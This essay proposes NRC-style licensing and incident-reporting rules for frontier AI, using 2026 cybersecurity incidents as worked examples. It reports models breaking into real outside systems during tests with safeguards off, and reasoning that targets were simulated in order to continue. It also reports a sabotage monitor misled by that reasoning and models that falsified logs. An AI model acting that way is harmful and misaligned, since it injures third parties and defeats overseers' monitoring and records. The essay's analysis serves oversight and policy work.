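In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It published a fuller analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

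### Operating limits and lost safeguards

An AI licence could set limits for safeguards much as technical specifications do for a reactor's equipment. For instance, it might allow a model to run without its hacking safeguards only in a sealed, monitored environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic already asks outside testers to keep such tests offline by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. A regulator could turn most of that list into licence conditions with little rewriting.

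Limits on what a model is capable of would be much harder to enforce than a requirement to keep a monitor switched on, because it is harder to tell whether they have been broken. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A threshold makes a poor trigger for a report if well-informed people can't tell whether a company has crossed it.

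The licence could require a report when a safeguard fails, even if nobody is hurt. In spring 2026 Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. The mistake caused no known injury, so the state laws would not require a report. But a regulator would want to know about it, because it could weaken any monitor that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

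Event reporting could produce more reports than an AI regulator can handle. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in which it trains its models, for faults ranging from broken tasks to flaws that could let the model cheat. An agency that received a report on each would be overwhelmed, as the NRC nearly was in the early 1980s. An AI regulator could copy the NRC's exemption for single failures that leave a backup working, but only if the developer had shown that the backup was independent.

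AI safeguards also change much faster than reactor pumps. Requiring the regulator to approve every change would delay improvements as well as mistakes. Developers would need to be free to make small changes without approval, provided they keep a record for inspectors.

### A quick call and a later explanation

Anthropic's accounts show why the NRC asks for the facts first and the causes later. On 30 July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and said that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. By September it thought instead that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

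An early report that had to give a cause would therefore have given the wrong one. An NRC-style phone call would have needed only the basic facts, and the NRC usually forgives honest mistakes in calls. The written report could then have corrected any errors.

Like the NRC, an AI agency could do useful work within hours of a report, though it would need staff on duty at all times and people able to understand the reports. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and stolen passwords stay dangerous until someone changes them. An agency could have helped to find the third victim and warned other developers to check their test environments. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own test environments, and it found its incidents within three days.

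### One cause, several safeguards

An incident with Mythos 5 closely parallels a single cause disabling two trains of a reactor safety system. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and carried on with its attack. Anthropic later ran a monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the attack as a simulation too. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

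The same bad argument could get past both the model's safety training and the monitor meant to catch failures of that training. A developer that counted these as two separate safeguards would overestimate its protection. To find such weaknesses, it has to test its safeguards together, including against a model that argues well.

This trigger could easily become too broad. A developer may use closely related models to write code, review it and watch for misbehaviour, so almost any flaw in one might affect the others. The NRC excludes dependencies that follow naturally from a plant's approved design, but an AI regulator should be wary of copying that exception. If it approved the use of one family of models for all these tasks, the exception would exclude the cases that matter most.

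### Inspection without blame, and penalties for hiding

The NRC decides which events to inspect by how dangerous they were, not by who was at fault. That approach would have suited the July incidents, because the open connection was in a contractor's test environment and both companies had missed it. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A licence could require this by holding the developer responsible for its contractors, as a reactor licensee is responsible for its plant.

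Without risk estimates, though, officials might inspect whatever made the news. Written criteria would help prevent this, and the NRC already uses some that don't require calculation, such as repeated failures or a fault that other plants might share.

A separate and heavier penalty for concealment would matter even more for AI than for reactors, because a developer holds almost all the evidence. The licence would have to require companies to keep their logs and protect employees who speak up. It should also treat companies leniently when they find their own faults, so that they keep looking. Anthropic's search was voluntary, and the company widened it to about 481 million transcripts after finding the fourth incident.

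Unlike a reactor, an AI model may itself falsify the record, as METR found OpenAI's models had done. A company that didn't know about the falsification should not face a penalty for wilful concealment. But the NRC's concept of careless disregard could cover a company that relied on logs it had reason to doubt.

### Steps before suspension

An AI regulator would need penalties stronger than a letter but weaker than a total shutdown. It might first require an outside review of the causes, then ban tests that run without safeguards, then pause some kinds of training or internal use, and suspend the whole licence only if these steps failed.

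Anthropic's response suggests that partial stops are practical. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside parties and briefly paused its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some training environments were still off.

Speed is a bigger difficulty, because the NRC allows itself 255 days to settle the colour of a finding, and a developer might release several new models in that time. An AI regulator would have to attach restrictions to an activity, such as testing without safeguards, so that they carried over to the next model. It would also need a power like the NRC's to issue immediately effective orders in cases that can't wait.

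Competition also makes this harder, because a long pause at one company may just let a rival get ahead, including one in a country without licences. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

### Three draft triggers, applied to the incidents

The following triggers are an illustration and come from no law or bill. They assume that the licence includes an approved safety plan.

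| Draft trigger | Call | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken limit.** A model running with reduced safeguards reaches a system outside the limits approved for that run. | Within 24 hours of discovery | Within 60 days |
| **Lost protection.** No working safeguard remained that could have stopped a model from seriously harming outsiders, whether or not it did. | Within 24 hours, if still true at discovery | Within 60 days |
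| **Shared cause.** One cause defeated, or could have defeated, two safeguards that the safety plan treats as independent. | None | Within 60 days |

On 23 July Anthropic's staff saw transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. The reporting period for the first trigger would start then, even though they didn't confirm the break-ins until the next day. The company would have to call the agency by 24 July. It could say that it had stopped the tests and was still looking for victims, then give an update once it had identified the three incidents.

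The second trigger would apply too. A safety plan could allow the company to switch off the hacking safeguards for a test, much as a plant can take a generator out of service for maintenance. But doing so meant the company was, in its own words, "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment. That configuration turned out to be open, so no dependable safeguard was left. Tests were still running when staff found the problem, so the second trigger would also require a call, and one call could cover both.

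Anthropic would report the monitor's weakness under the third trigger. It seems to have discovered the weakness only during its later analysis, so the 60 days would start later. It could still put everything in one report.

The first written report would be due on 21 September. Anthropic had published its analysis by 10 September, at most 49 days after the discovery, and it contained much of what an LER would. It covered how staff found the incidents, what each model did, which safeguards would have worked and what the company was changing. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but the NRC's rule requires causes only "if known". The 60-day deadline therefore looks realistic for a developer that takes the work seriously.

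The agency would decide by about 30 July whether to send a team. The break-ins would justify the equivalent of an augmented inspection team, with outside experts, because they had affected several outside organisations and involved three models, and another developer had just reported something similar. The team would ask how the connection came to be open, why nobody noticed and whether other developers had the same fault. Other staff would consider violations later. If the licence had required Anthropic to check the isolation before each test, Anthropic might well have broken that requirement, but a company with a clean record that found and fixed the problem itself would probably pay no fine.

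Anthropic arranged something similar to an inspection when it signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended only if both sides agree, whereas an inspection team would not need the company's consent.

Reporting rules triggered by discovery would not have revealed the incidents sooner. The first three dated back as far as April, and the fourth had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The remedy, as after Davis-Besse, would be to require companies to look for problems, in this case by regularly reviewing the logs of their riskiest tests.

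### What transfers badly

**Numerical risk thresholds.** The NRC can base inspections on the chance of core damage because engineers largely agree on how a core melts and have long records of how often pumps fail. There is no accepted model of how an AI system's misbehaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

Developers can rerun an event, which reactor analysts cannot do. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from points in its transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also built a simulated hacking test that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

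These figures look a little like conditional probabilities, since they estimate the chance of harm once other things have gone wrong. But the tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The results can help compare models and show which safeguards need work, but they can't support a rule that triggers an inspection at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 1,000,000.

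**Shutting down a published or stolen model.** A reactor stays in one place, and the NRC can take back its fuel. If a company has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, neither an order to the company nor a kill switch can stop the other copies. Most of the protection therefore has to come before release, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues considered a development licence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing an open model as deployment, so its ban would at least apply at publication, the last point at which it could work. After a theft, prompt reporting might still help the government trace the thief or warn likely targets.

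**Inspection without settled standards.** A resident inspector can compare a plant with its technical specifications. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI has nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of a model, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants outsiders to act more like scientists for now, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

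This is a convincing argument against copying the NRC's colour ratings, which would make what is still guesswork look precise. It is a weaker argument against checking simpler things, such as whether a test environment was sealed or whether anyone read the alerts.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, as Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, but the arrangement compares less well with the NRC's resident inspectors.

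| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At least two at every plant | Six |
| Basis for being there | Federal regulation | The company's consent |
| What they see | Control room, logbooks, tests and fault records | Internal tools and staff, roughly as the company's own risk assessors do |
| What they measure against | The licence and the regulations | The company's own commitments, and METR's judgement |
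| Safeguards for independence | Postings of at most seven years, and little socialising with plant staff | The company says evaluators should hold no equity in it |
| What can follow | Findings, fines and orders | A published report |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have blocked altogether, though it removed nothing.

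Redaction is still a serious limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors, which is a fair concern. The NRC also withholds some information from the public, but its inspectors can pass secret evidence to people who can order a shutdown. METR's only power is to publish, so it loses more when a company redacts its evidence.

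Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, and METR's social ties make the NRC's rules on socialising look sensible. But a government that began inspecting tomorrow would probably struggle to hire people with METR's expertise. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

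OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. A licence could settle such arguments by requiring access, letting the regulator choose the assessors, and giving it their unredacted reports.

### Is nuclear power the right comparison?

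The case for comparing the two industries is that in both, an accident could hurt many people who had no say in the risk, and the company knows far more than anyone outside it. The worst accidents are also too rare to learn from directly, so a regulator has to study failures that did little harm. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that licensing requirements are common in "safety-critical" fields. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for the comparison, because models broke into real systems when ordinary safeguards failed, much as a pump fails because of bad maintenance.

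The first argument against it is that the technologies differ. Reactors are few, stay in one place and obey well-understood physics, while frontier models have thousands of uses, are easy to copy and may be out of date within months. The NRC can set a limit for a pump because engineers know what the pump has to do in an accident. An AI regulator would often be guessing, and could set a limit that is too strict or too loose. A mistaken limit might also take safety staff away from more useful work.

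A licence also has drawbacks even if the comparison holds. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, so a licence might protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. Every delay also postpones any good the models would have done. Critics can point out that the president and Congress are now pressing the NRC to cut its requirements because they consider them too slow and expensive. Supporters can answer that these requirements accumulated over decades, and that an AI licence could start with a short list of safeguards and apply only to the few companies that train the largest models.

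Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites banking rather than nuclear power as the precedent for embedded evaluators. Banking may well be the better model for inspection, because banks, like AI companies, differ from one another and keep changing what they do. Nuclear regulation is more useful as a model for event reporting, where the main problem is a safeguard that has stopped working while everything else still looks normal.
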